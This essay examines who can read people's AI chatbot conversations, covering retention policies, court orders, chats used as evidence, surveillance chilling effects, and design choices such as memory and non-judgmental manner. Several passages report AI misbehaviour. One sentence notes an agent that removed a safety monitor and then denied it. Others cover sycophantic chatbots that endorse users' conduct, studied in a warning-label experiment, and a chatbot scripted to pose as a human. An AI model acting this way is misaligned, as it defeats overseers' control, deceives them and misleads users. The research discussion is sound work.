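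Suppose the woman with the card debt types "I owe $14,000 and my husband doesn't know" into ChatGPT on her personal account. The message goes to a company server, which has to process her actual words to answer. The messaging app Signal encrypts messages so that even Signal can't read them. The main AI services offer nothing comparable, according to The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a guide from about September 2026.

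OpenAI then keeps the chat in her account until she deletes it. Under the June 2026 rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from her screen at once and from the company's systems within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already unlinked the chat from her account. Anthropic also promises deletion within 30 days in most cases.

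Software scans chats for signs of violence or self-harm and passes worrying ones to human reviewers. OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that it tells the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Anthropic says it may disclose limited information if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent serious harm. A confession about credit cards is unlikely to be flagged or disclosed for these reasons.

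The companies may also train new models on her chats. OpenAI lets consumers turn this off, and by default it does not train on data from business customers. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that consumers would choose whether to allow training, and that it would keep their chats for up to five years if they agreed. In 2025, Google warned in its Gemini privacy notice that human reviewers read some chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even after the user deleted them.

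If ChatGPT's memory is on, the debt may also come up months later when she asks for holiday ideas. A temporary chat adds nothing to that memory, but OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says such a chat can still use existing memories unless the user turns personalization off. OpenAI may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

Her husband could read the message without relying on any of these rules if he knows her password. Her employer could read it if she typed it into a work account. Companies manage those accounts much as they manage email, and Anthropic gives some administrators tools for viewing chats and files. A work account tends to give her more privacy from the AI company, which usually agrees not to train on the chats, but less from her boss.

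### When deleted chats were not deleted

A court can override these rules after a user has relied on them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep chat data that it would normally delete. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, she reasoned that even short-lived data can become important once a lawsuit begins. She refused to reconsider a few days later, but on 9 October 2025 she approved an agreement that ended the duty to keep deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already set aside. Someone who deleted a chat that July may have thought it was gone by August, when OpenAI was still storing it separately for the lawsuit.

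Many users learned of the order only afterwards. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* describes an angry post about deleted chats that drew more than a million views on X. The views are evidence of attention, but they don't show that anyone changed what they typed.

The publishers then asked for the chats themselves. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 and rejected the argument that it would invade users' privacy, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI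 President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers' lawyers want to know whether ChatGPT reproduces articles, and a protective order limits what they can do with the logs, so they are less of a threat than almost any other stranger who could read a confession. But anonymizing a log removes only the account details, and people often identify themselves in the text by naming their street or employer.

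### Chats as evidence

Police and opposing lawyers are more worrying readers. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases in two years in which somebody cited chatbot logs. The number of investigations that use them is probably much higher, because police and litigants do not have to present everything they collect.

The logs often came from the users' own devices. A student in Missouri let the police search his phone. They found that, on the night somebody damaged 17 cars in a campus car park, he had asked ChatGPT whether there was any way "they could know it was me". He later pleaded guilty. In Michigan, a salesman whose former employer was suing him had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. His lawyer offered his devices for a search, the employer found the question, and the judge made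 him pay part of the employer's legal fees.

Requests to the company are rarer but growing. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so this was roughly one account for every ten million weekly users.

Some conversations, such as a client's confidential talks with a lawyer, are legally privileged, so a court cannot normally make anyone reveal them. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude to work out possible defenses after learning that he was under criminal investigation. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home. On 17 February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in New York that prosecutors could use them. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026)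 notes that neither the judge nor the parties knew of any earlier case on the question.

According to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not an attorney, so it can't have a client. Heppner had also used it without instructions from his lawyers, which undermined his claim to the separate protection for material that lawyers prepare for a trial. Rakoff added that the chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect and disclose them.

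An analysis in Lawfare agrees with the result but argues that Rakoff should have stopped before the last point. That point has the widest consequences, because many ordinary email and storage services that lawyers use every day for confidential work reserve similar rights. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning also applies to some business services.

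One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and a Texas court has since held that a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute was privileged, Amiram Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*. More than a dozen large US law firms have advised clients on keeping their chats out of court, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that talking to an AI should have the same protection as talking to a doctor or a lawyer, but no legislature has granted that protection so far.

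If the woman's marriage ends in a contested divorce, her husband's lawyer could ask for her chats, and under current law she would have a hard time refusing.

### Do people hold back from distant readers?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or inquiry for fear of who might see it. The best evidence comes from technology older than AI assistants. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency, and millions of people learned how much internet traffic the agency collected. Researchers could compare online behaviour before and after the publication.

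Jon Penney (2016) took 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before an event and asks whether the later months depart from it. In simplified form,

V(t) = a + b·t + c·A(t) + d·(t − T)·A(t)

where V is the number of views in month t, T is June 2013, and A is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c measures a sudden jump or drop, and d measures a change in the slope. Penney found both. Views fell at once, by between 20% and 30% according to press reports at the time, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same break.

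Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's public data on search volumes for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be. Their method compares two changes:

D = (S₂ − S₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

The estimate is the change in searches for sensitive terms from before to after June 2013, minus the change in searches for neutral terms. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed all searching, such as summer holidays. Searches that people thought might get them into trouble fell by a few percent. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell, although an American spy agency has little interest in such searches.

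The great strength of both studies is that they measured what people did, but neither shows who stopped or why. Views of terrorism articles also depend on the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the leaks, probably raised Penney's "before" figures. Some people who stopped searching on Google may have continued on a search engine that promised not to track them. A large drop in one month is also little evidence of what happened in the following years, once surveillance was no longer news.

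The same design would suit the 2025 preservation order, with sensitive chats as S and recipe requests as N. Outside researchers would need OpenAI's data to run the study.

### Readers in the same account

Song and colleagues studied people whose readers are relatives, friends and coworkers, and so less abstract than distant readers. They surveyed 245 Koreans who share a subscription to an AI service, mostly ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people, 20 from the survey and 16 referred by others. They recruited survey respondents by snowball sampling, starting with their own contacts and spreading through those people's contacts, so the percentages describe this group and not Korean users in general.

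Privacy was the rule people mentioned most, but they often broke it. Of the 36 interviewees, 30 admitted to looking at other people's chats. Some were curious, some wanted to check that nobody was using up the quota, and some wanted to learn how others phrased their requests. A married couple who shared one account gave opposite answers when asked separately whether reading each other's chats was allowed. Looking at other people's chats also made people feel watched themselves, and one described being "both the watcher and the watched".

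Before typing anything, some participants dropped the question, left out details or changed their tone. One used more formal and polite language because other people could see every word. Others asked freely, then deleted or edited the chat. One participant deleted everything in case a colleague concluded "she only works" and another "she doesn't even know this". Still others kept a free account for private questions.

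The third response was to perform for other readers. A participant who practised English with the assistant polished the wording so that it would look better to whoever read it. Another hoped that a visible chat would "rub off in a good way" on the rest. Both were using their chats with the assistant to manage other people's impressions. A shared log can therefore exaggerate users' diligence as well as leave out what embarrasses them.

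People's concerns depended on who else could read the conversation. Those who shared with family or friends avoided trivial or embarrassing topics, while those who split the cost, often with people they knew less well, worried more about leaking personal data. Some deliberately chose to share with strangers. One turned down a plan to share with close friends because it made the participant feel "almost shy". A stranger with a password is arguably the greater security risk, so these users cared more about their social image than about what somebody could do with the record.

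All of this is self-reported. People rarely invent a habit of snooping, so 30 out of 36 is more likely to be too low than too high for this group. Self-censorship is easier to exaggerate because it makes the speaker look prudent. Song's team had no logs and no comparison with people who use an account alone, so the study could not measure how much anyone held back. Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer (2013), whom the team cites, measured something similar on Facebook. Over 17 days, 71% of 3.9 million users typed at least one post or comment and then did not publish it, though some had probably just been interrupted.

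Other users couldn't see the posts people drafted on Facebook but never published, whereas drafts worked out in a chat with an assistant are part of the record. That record contains what Song and colleagues call "cognitive traces" of how a person framed a problem, what they tried first, where they were unsure and when they lost their temper. Unlike a Netflix viewing history or a finished report, a chat log also shows the conclusions a person rejected. Michael Price, a defense lawyer whom Waldvogel and De Vynck interviewed, said of such logs that "there's no guessing at what your thought process is".

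He may be too confident. People ask about things they don't intend to do. If the woman types "what happens if I just stop paying?", she could be planning to default, or she could be frightened and want somebody to talk her out of it. A lender's lawyer would have the question in writing and could choose the first reading.

### Trusting the companion and hiding from the company

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps such as Replika, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They borrow a distinction between horizontal privacy, which concerns whoever the user is talking to, and vertical privacy, which concerns the institution that runs the channel. On social media these are a friend and a platform, but with a companion app they are the same piece of software.

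The users still distinguished the companion from the company behind it. One thought her Replika would not judge her because "she's just a bot", and could not gossip because it knew none of her friends. Another said the company worried him more than the technology did. So they told the companion about their health, their families and their sex lives, but withheld details that could identify them. Several used a false name, and others refused to share photos, reasoning that nobody could trace plain text. Some worried more about the company losing their chats than keeping them, because the friendship consisted of those chats.

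Most also described opening up over time, as the companion remembered more and seemed more human. One user was more careful with ChatGPT, which felt like a clever box to put information into. These accounts fit the idea that human-like cues build rapport. But they are retrospective and come from people who had stayed with their companions, so the interviews would have missed anyone whom a good memory had frightened off.

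Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for their mental health. They left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. Ten participants hid or disguised details. A woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot for a story "as if this is a 65-year-old woman in a book" and then discussed her own troubles as the character's. The ten said these precautions made them far more comfortable disclosing feelings. The other eleven took no precautions because they trusted the company, thought resistance was pointless or wanted their data to help others.

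Thirteen of the 21 had never read a privacy policy, and seven believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered their chats. HIPAA generally covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, not general chatbots. Some of this candor therefore rested on a mistake, and people might be less candid if they knew the law did not cover their chats.

These precautions work against some readers and not others. The table applies the rules above to the two most common ones.

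| Possible reader | False name or disguised details | Deleting the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or relative on the same account | Little help, since they know who else uses it | Works at once, if they haven't looked yet |
| Employer, on a work account | Little help, since the employer assigned the account | Depends on the employer's retention settings |
| The company's reviewers | Hides a name in the text but not the account | Works within 30 days, with exceptions |
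| Police or lawyers with the user's phone | No help | Works if done early, but deleting during a lawsuit can count as destroying evidence |
| Lawyers with a court order to the company | Helps if the company also strips out account details | Works only if the company has finished deleting before the order |

The interviewees mostly guarded against hackers, advertisers and the company. The court cases came largely from phones, where a false name protects nobody.

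### The argument for private reasoning

The legal scholar Neil Richards has argued since 2008 for intellectual privacy, which is protection from surveillance or interference while people are forming ideas. He observes that law in free countries protects speech, but that before people say something in public, they have usually thought about it, read about it and tried it out on someone they trust. New ideas are often clumsy or offensive at that stage. Richards argues that if people believe somebody is watching, they will keep to safe, conventional ideas, and unusual ones will never reach the point where freedom of speech could protect them.

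Talking to an assistant combines private thinking, reading and confiding in a trusted friend. The woman with the debt might spend an evening considering bankruptcy, a second job, lying to her husband or leaving him, then decide to tell him the truth. He needs to hear the truth, but reading about the other options she considered would do neither of them much good.

The weak step in Richards's argument is the claim that watched people become conventional. Penney found that readers avoided certain topics, and Marthews and Tucker found the same for people using search engines. This gives the claim some support, but neither study measured what people thought. Research on accountability shows that people can consider more sides of a question when they expect to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. But most of that research concerns an audience for the finished judgment,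 while Richards is concerned with the thinking that comes before it.

Ethan Bernstein's factory experiment (2012) comes closest to testing that difference, although it concerned assembling devices, not ideas. At a huge mobile phone plant in southern China, built so that managers could see every production line, Bernstein first placed Chinese-speaking students on the lines as ordinary workers. They found that the other workers had invented faster methods but went back to the official procedure when a manager came near, because explaining the new one took time and might bring trouble. Bernstein then had curtains hung around a few randomly chosen lines. Those lines produced 10% to 15% more, and the gain lasted for the months that the experiment ran.

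This study measured behaviour in a real workplace with random assignment, and it is the strongest evidence in favour of shielding work in progress. However, it covered only a handful of lines in one factory. The curtain also kept out distractions and may have made the workers behind it feel special. Those workers could still see one another, so they benefited from privacy as a group, and the result may not carry over to someone using a chatbot alone.

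The managers could no longer see how the employees behind the curtain worked, but they still counted the phones. A teacher who marks the essay without reading the chat log does the same. If she demands the log to check for cheating, she removes that privacy. She may have a good reason, but students will then do what the factory workers did and produce a log that looks like the official procedure.

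### The case for review

Some chats with assistants contain warnings of violence. In May 2026 the FBI, acting on information from OpenAI, told police in Florida that a man had spent months describing to ChatGPT how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. The police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. Earlier that year OpenAI had reported a man in Brazil who wrote that he wanted to hire somebody to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and the Brazilian authorities arrested him. A ban on anyone reading chats would have left the woman, the Brazilian man and his son in more danger.

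The hardest case is the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed five students and an education assistant. Lee (2026), a lawyer, explains in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter in June 2025 for violent content, but a second account stayed active. OpenAI had not told the police, and Altman later apologized. A US judge has refused to keep the logs sealed and scheduled their release for 8 December 2026, with narrow redactions. OpenAI had already read enough to ban the user, so more scanning would not obviously have helped, but a different decision about what to do next might have.

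OpenAI now describes its criteria for reporting users to the police as flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target or a date. Looser criteria flag more dangerous people, but also many more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 others. Those others would include crime novelists, worried parents and people who were briefly angry, and someone would have to read all the flagged users' chats to find the attackers.

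Review can still largely coexist with private reasoning, because the reviewers are mostly not the people users need privacy from. Richards worries about anyone who could punish an idea, and Bernstein's workers hid from managers who could discipline them. Someone thinking through a debt has much less to fear from a reviewer who looks only at flagged chats, acts only on danger to others and never reports to the user's boss, spouse or lender. As written, the 2026 rules for personal accounts are close to this.

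Privacy protections fail when a record is kept after it has served its purpose. OpenAI keeps a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety, and during that time a court can order it to keep the chat longer for another reason, as one did in the copyright case. Deleting unflagged chats sooner would reduce this problem but would also reduce safety somewhat, since a threat sometimes becomes clear only when somebody reads back through a month of messages. Courts could also reduce the problem by treating these records like a doctor's notes, which lawyers can obtain in some cases but not simply by asking.

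The conflict is sharpest for people who might harm themselves. The survey respondent with bipolar disorder confides in a chatbot because, unlike a therapist, it cannot insist on a hospital stay. That trust is still mostly justified, because OpenAI's rule on telling the police covers harm to others and not self-harm, though the company has begun to involve the parents of teenagers. Each extension of the rule would reach some people in time and give others a reason to stop confiding. The company could count the people it rescued but not those who stopped, because they would leave no log.

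## Design choices for assistants

Rules about reporting users to the police are one of several design choices that affect how freely people talk to an assistant. Its maker also decides whether it has a name and a voice, whether it comments on what users have done, what it remembers, and how much users can learn about and control who reads their chats. The table compares six of these choices with a plain text assistant that has none of them. Most of the entries are predictions, because the experiments behind them used scripted chatbots, recorded voices or human listeners.

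| Design choice | Honesty when lying pays | Candor | Deliberation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, voice or face | Little change | More words, perhaps fewer discreditable admissions | A moving face may slow hard thinking | Mixed |
| Moral comment | Perhaps fewer large lies | Lower | Drifts towards what the assistant approves of | Indirect |
| Memory across chats | Perhaps higher, since stories must match | Could rise or fall | Harder to drop an old position | Weak |
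| Notice about who can read | Little change, unless it describes a check | Lower if users fear the readers | More caution about sensitive topics | Moderate for caution, weak otherwise |
| Temporary or on-device mode | Perhaps slightly lower | Higher | Freer | Indirect |
| Privacy controls | Unclear | Same admissions, fewer identifying details | Unclear | One good experiment |

### Manner and memory

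A name or a voice alone probably changes little. Students in the Zurich coin-flip study were not noticeably more honest with a recorded voice than with an online form. A human-like name did not significantly change what people were willing to tell a chatbot. A full persona may have a larger effect, but its direction is unclear. People wrote more to a chatbot when researchers introduced it as a human, while students admitted less drinking to one that seemed to follow what they said. The clearest evidence on deliberation concerns moving faces. Park and Catrambone's animated head slowed students down on hard puzzles, so an animated face might also make it harder to work through a list of debts.

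Moral judgment from an assistant would probably make users less candid. In the experiments Vereckey describes, people with embarrassing problems turned to an AI largely because they expected it not to judge them. An assistant that calls the woman with the card debt irresponsible loses that advantage. It also shows her what it approves of, so she might describe a thriftier month than she had, much as job applicants in Goergen's studies slanted their answers towards what they thought an AI valued.

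A remark about consequences carries less of this risk. If her cards charge 22% a year, a $14,000 debt costs about $257 a month in interest, so paying $250 a month will never clear it. She needs to know that, and telling her this doesn't judge her character. It may also help if the assistant asks how the debt arose before remarking on anything, because she then gives her account before she learns its opinions, although she will know them next time.

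If an assistant remembers past conversations, a user's behaviour can have later consequences. Real observers raised generosity about twice as much when participants expected their behaviour to affect how they were treated later. An assistant that can compare what a user says in June with what they said in March might discourage lies in a similar way, but studies of generosity can't show by how much. The evidence on candor is self-reported and conflicting. Companion-app users described opening up as the software remembered more about them, but some people who shared an account deleted their chats so that others would not see them. Memory could also affect deliberation, because people who state a position before thinking it over tend to defend it, and a stored plan could have the same effect. However, a stored plan would also spare a user in debt from explaining the debt every time.

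### Readers and controls

Disclosing who can read a chat should make some users more careful. Views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the Snowden leaks, which is good evidence that people react to news of remote monitoring. But Schick's participants answered questions about alcohol the same way whether or not they thought researchers would review the answers immediately. The effect probably depends on whether the reader could do anything to the user. The Zurich students lied to a machine even though they could expect a person to see their totals later, so telling users that someone may read their chats later may do little for honesty.

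The company may keep a copy of a temporary chat for a while, but it never receives text typed into a model that runs entirely on the user's device. An on-device model should help candor most among people who fear the record and least among those who are embarrassed by the assistant's reply. It also doesn't stop a spouse or police officer who has the phone from reading the chat. Models small enough to run on a phone are less capable, and people weigh an adviser's competence against the risk of judgment. Someone who switches to one might get more privacy but worse advice, and go back to the larger model.

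*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves when an interview chatbot lets them edit what they said. The chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI for job interviews, including whether they had hidden doing so. Afterwards, 66 people submitted their transcripts unchanged, 62 could edit them freely, and 60 could edit them with software that underlined identifying details such as names, dates, places and employers. For each detail, the software offered either a generic label or a vaguer phrase, such as "local school district" in place of the district's name.

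With the software, people removed 41.2% of the identifying details. People who edited freely ended up with 2.6% more of them. They made few edits, and of the 24 edits the researchers classified, only 7 hid or removed anything. The others mostly fixed typos or completed or changed answers.

With the software, people edited nearly half of their messages about their education, but no more than 2.3% of those about feeling nervous, whether using AI was acceptable, or hiding their use of it. This is partly because the software flagged only identifying details. But the free editors, who had no such prompt, also barely changed their answers on these subjects. Like the companion-app users, people seem to have been content to keep their confessions and remove the details that identified them.

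Answers were about as relevant, clear and specific with the software (4.95 on an eight-point scale) as without any editing (4.92). Li and colleagues also report no significant difference for free editing (5.24), but their margins of error suggest that those answers were slightly better.

The software may also have led people to share fewer identifying details before they edited anything. The final transcripts of people who could edit had 0.107 identifying details per message, compared with 0.247 in the group that could not. If editing removed 41.2% of the details, the first group's transcripts had about 0.18 per message before editing, still fewer than the other group's. People in that group knew from the beginning that software would check the transcript, which may explain this difference, but so could chance. The subject was only moderately sensitive, and people might edit an interview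 about debt or illness differently.

### When not judging becomes agreeing

A designer who makes an assistant seem less judgmental should expect more candor and, where people can gain by lying, more lying. A less judgmental manner suits a debt adviser, because its clients gain nothing by deceiving it. It is a bad choice for an insurer's claims assistant, where checks would work better than claimants' fear of disapproval. The insurer could ask for receipts and explain how it audits claims. In Protte and Djawadi's experiment, liars exaggerated far more to a machine auditor when they did not know its rules.

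An assistant that never judges users can also end up flattering them. It can tell a woman that her plan won't work without condemning her for her spending, but a model that tends to please users may tell her that the plan and the spending are both reasonable. One proposed remedy is to warn users about this tendency, and lawmakers in the United States have considered requiring warning labels.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on warning labels as a remedy. The researchers recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a paid research website, and analysed data from 2,610. Each person discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as having excluded somebody, over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever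 the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no measurable effect, probably because people already knew. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and they did not reliably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to apologise and make things better.

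Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection. That seems right as practical advice, but the gap between perception and influence is less clear than the title suggests. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, and lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which is not much more. The drops in people's belief that they were right could be chance, while the drop in perceived objectivity is just large enough not to be. The researchers had also decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would not matter, and only one of the four comparisons between a flattery warning and no label ruled out an effect that large. The warnings could therefore have a small benefit. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment shows how little a label helps but not how much harm the flattery did. Earlier experiments,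 which included a chatbot that did not flatter, found that flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

A label doesn't change the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model instead, for example by having it ask questions that help users reason before it offers an opinion. This would also keep the assistant from sounding as if it were judging the user.

### One debt and three assistants

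Suppose the woman asks three assistants about the $14,000 she has spent on clothes and restaurants. The first is a plain text tool that keeps no record of the conversation and gives her a repayment plan. The second, Maya, has a photograph and a warm manner, and tells her that anyone would treat herself after a year like hers. The third remembers her plan in March to stop eating out and points out that she spent $600 in restaurants in May.

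In the table, "measured" means an experiment found the difference in a similar comparison, though not with debts or these three designs. "Inferred" means the prediction is based on related findings.

| Predicted difference from the plain tool | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| She writes more to Maya | Measured on less shameful subjects | Longer answers to chatbots with a human identity or a woman's photo |
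| She is vaguer with Maya about where the money went | Inferred | Students admitted less drinking when a chatbot's replies followed the conversation |
| She feels more justified after talking to Maya | Measured for personal conflicts, inferred for debt | Earlier comparisons of flattering and non-flattering chatbots |
| She makes more excuses to the third assistant | Inferred | People justified themselves more to human advisers than to AI |
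| She tells the third assistant that she kept to her budget when she didn't | Inferred | People slant their answers towards what an AI seems to value |
| She weighs objections if the third assistant asks for reasons before she decides, and defends herself if it comments afterwards | Measured with human audiences, inferred for AI | Experiments on accountability |

The user would probably give the plain tool the frankest account in the first conversation, but it might never ask why the debt grew. By June the third assistant could give her much better advice, if she still tells it the truth. Maya's warmth would help if the user were afraid to start at all, but would do harm if it persuaded her that nothing needed to change.

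A better design could borrow from all three. It would have a plain manner, ask how the debt arose, and then raise the interest problem without remarking on her character. It would remember the March plan only if she wanted it to. If she had asked it to remind her about restaurants, a reminder would apply her own rule, so it should feel less like the assistant's verdict on her, though this is also an inference.

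### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI rewrote its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Anthropic's document, a constitution for Claude, is dated January 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

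The two take similar approaches to judging users. Under the Spec, GPT can point out something a user may regret, such as an angry email, but should not treat its guess about what they will eventually want as a decision they have made. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that GPT should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. One of OpenAI's examples, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), comes close to the woman's case. A user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait, instead of ordering it straight away or refusing. Under the Spec, GPT should also avoid turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

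Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) likewise treats unrequested moralising as a fault, along with flattery. It also rules out white lies, which many people would tell a friend who was ashamed of a debt. Claude should therefore be able to avoid condemning the woman, but it should not tell her that the spending was sensible if it thinks otherwise.

OpenAI has more detailed rules on memory, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Under these rules, GPT should not use what it knows about a user merely because it is available, and should separate what the user said from what it inferred. If a woman has told GPT that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in an email it drafts to her colleagues. It must also not claim that something has been deleted or forgotten unless it knows this is true. The Spec still includes the broader commitment from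 OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) to "safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI". Anthropic counts privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and wants Claude to refuse when businesses try to use it to collect users' data illegally.

The companies differ most on human-like self-presentation. In 2025 OpenAI called the assistant "fundamentally a tool". The new Spec drops a rule about being warm, leaves most of the model's personality to users' preferences, and asks GPT to encourage users' ties with other people instead of replacing them. Mowshowitz regrets the loss of another old rule, "love humanity", and objects to treating it as a matter of style. Anthropic describes Claude as a new kind of entity with a character of its own, and says Claude may express something like emotions where appropriate. Businesses can give Claude another name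 and personality, but it must not deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human. The script that introduced a chatbot as Sam, a human research assistant, would break that rule.

These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin notes that a week earlier the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic states that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. Even a model that followed its document perfectly could not control how long the company keeps the logs or whom a court allows to read them.

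### Drawing out what is not private

A company can make an assistant feel more private than it is. A gentle manner or a promise not to judge lowers the user's fear of the assistant, but the chat still reaches the company's servers. The user agrees to confide in one listener, and others may get the record. The objection is that this resembles deception even if every sentence in the privacy policy is true, particularly when the company profits from the data. Kwesi's interviewees mistakenly believed that US health privacy law protected what they confided, and the company benefited whether or not it had encouraged the mistake.

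Li's experiment shows how easily people's sense of privacy control can differ from the control they have. On a five-point scale, people who edited freely rated their sense of privacy control at 3.92 and people with the software rated theirs at 4.08. That difference could be chance, although only the second group had removed much. The researchers then asked everyone in both groups for the unedited transcript too. They could refuse without losing any pay, but all 122 agreed. By then the text had passed through OpenAI's models, which ran the interview. The study had informed consent and careful storage, but a company could offer the same editing screen, keep the originals and probably receive few complaints.

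One argument for less intimidating assistants is that candor helps the person who is candid. Someone who hides why a debt grew may get a repayment plan that doesn't address the cause. People could also seek help earlier, or seek help they would otherwise avoid, if they did not fear the listener. Requiring every assistant to feel like a courtroom for the sake of fairness would leave many users worse off.

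That reply works only if what users are told about access is accurate. Vereckey reports that Eric So also wants companies to be open about how they use customers' data. A fair test is whether the woman would have written the same thing if she had known who could read it. If an accurate notice makes her leave out her husband's name, the company loses data she never meant to give it, and she can still get good advice about the cards.

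Most of Kwesi's interviewees had never read a privacy policy, so an accurate one would not have informed them. A short notice beside the text box would reach more people, and it should name the readers who matter to that user, such as an employer on a work account. It should also state what the company can't promise. In the summer of 2025, an assistant that told a ChatGPT user a deleted chat was gone for good would often have been wrong, because a court had ordered OpenAI to keep such chats. OpenAI's new rule against unsupported claims of deletion would forbid that assurance, and some users would stop typing without it.
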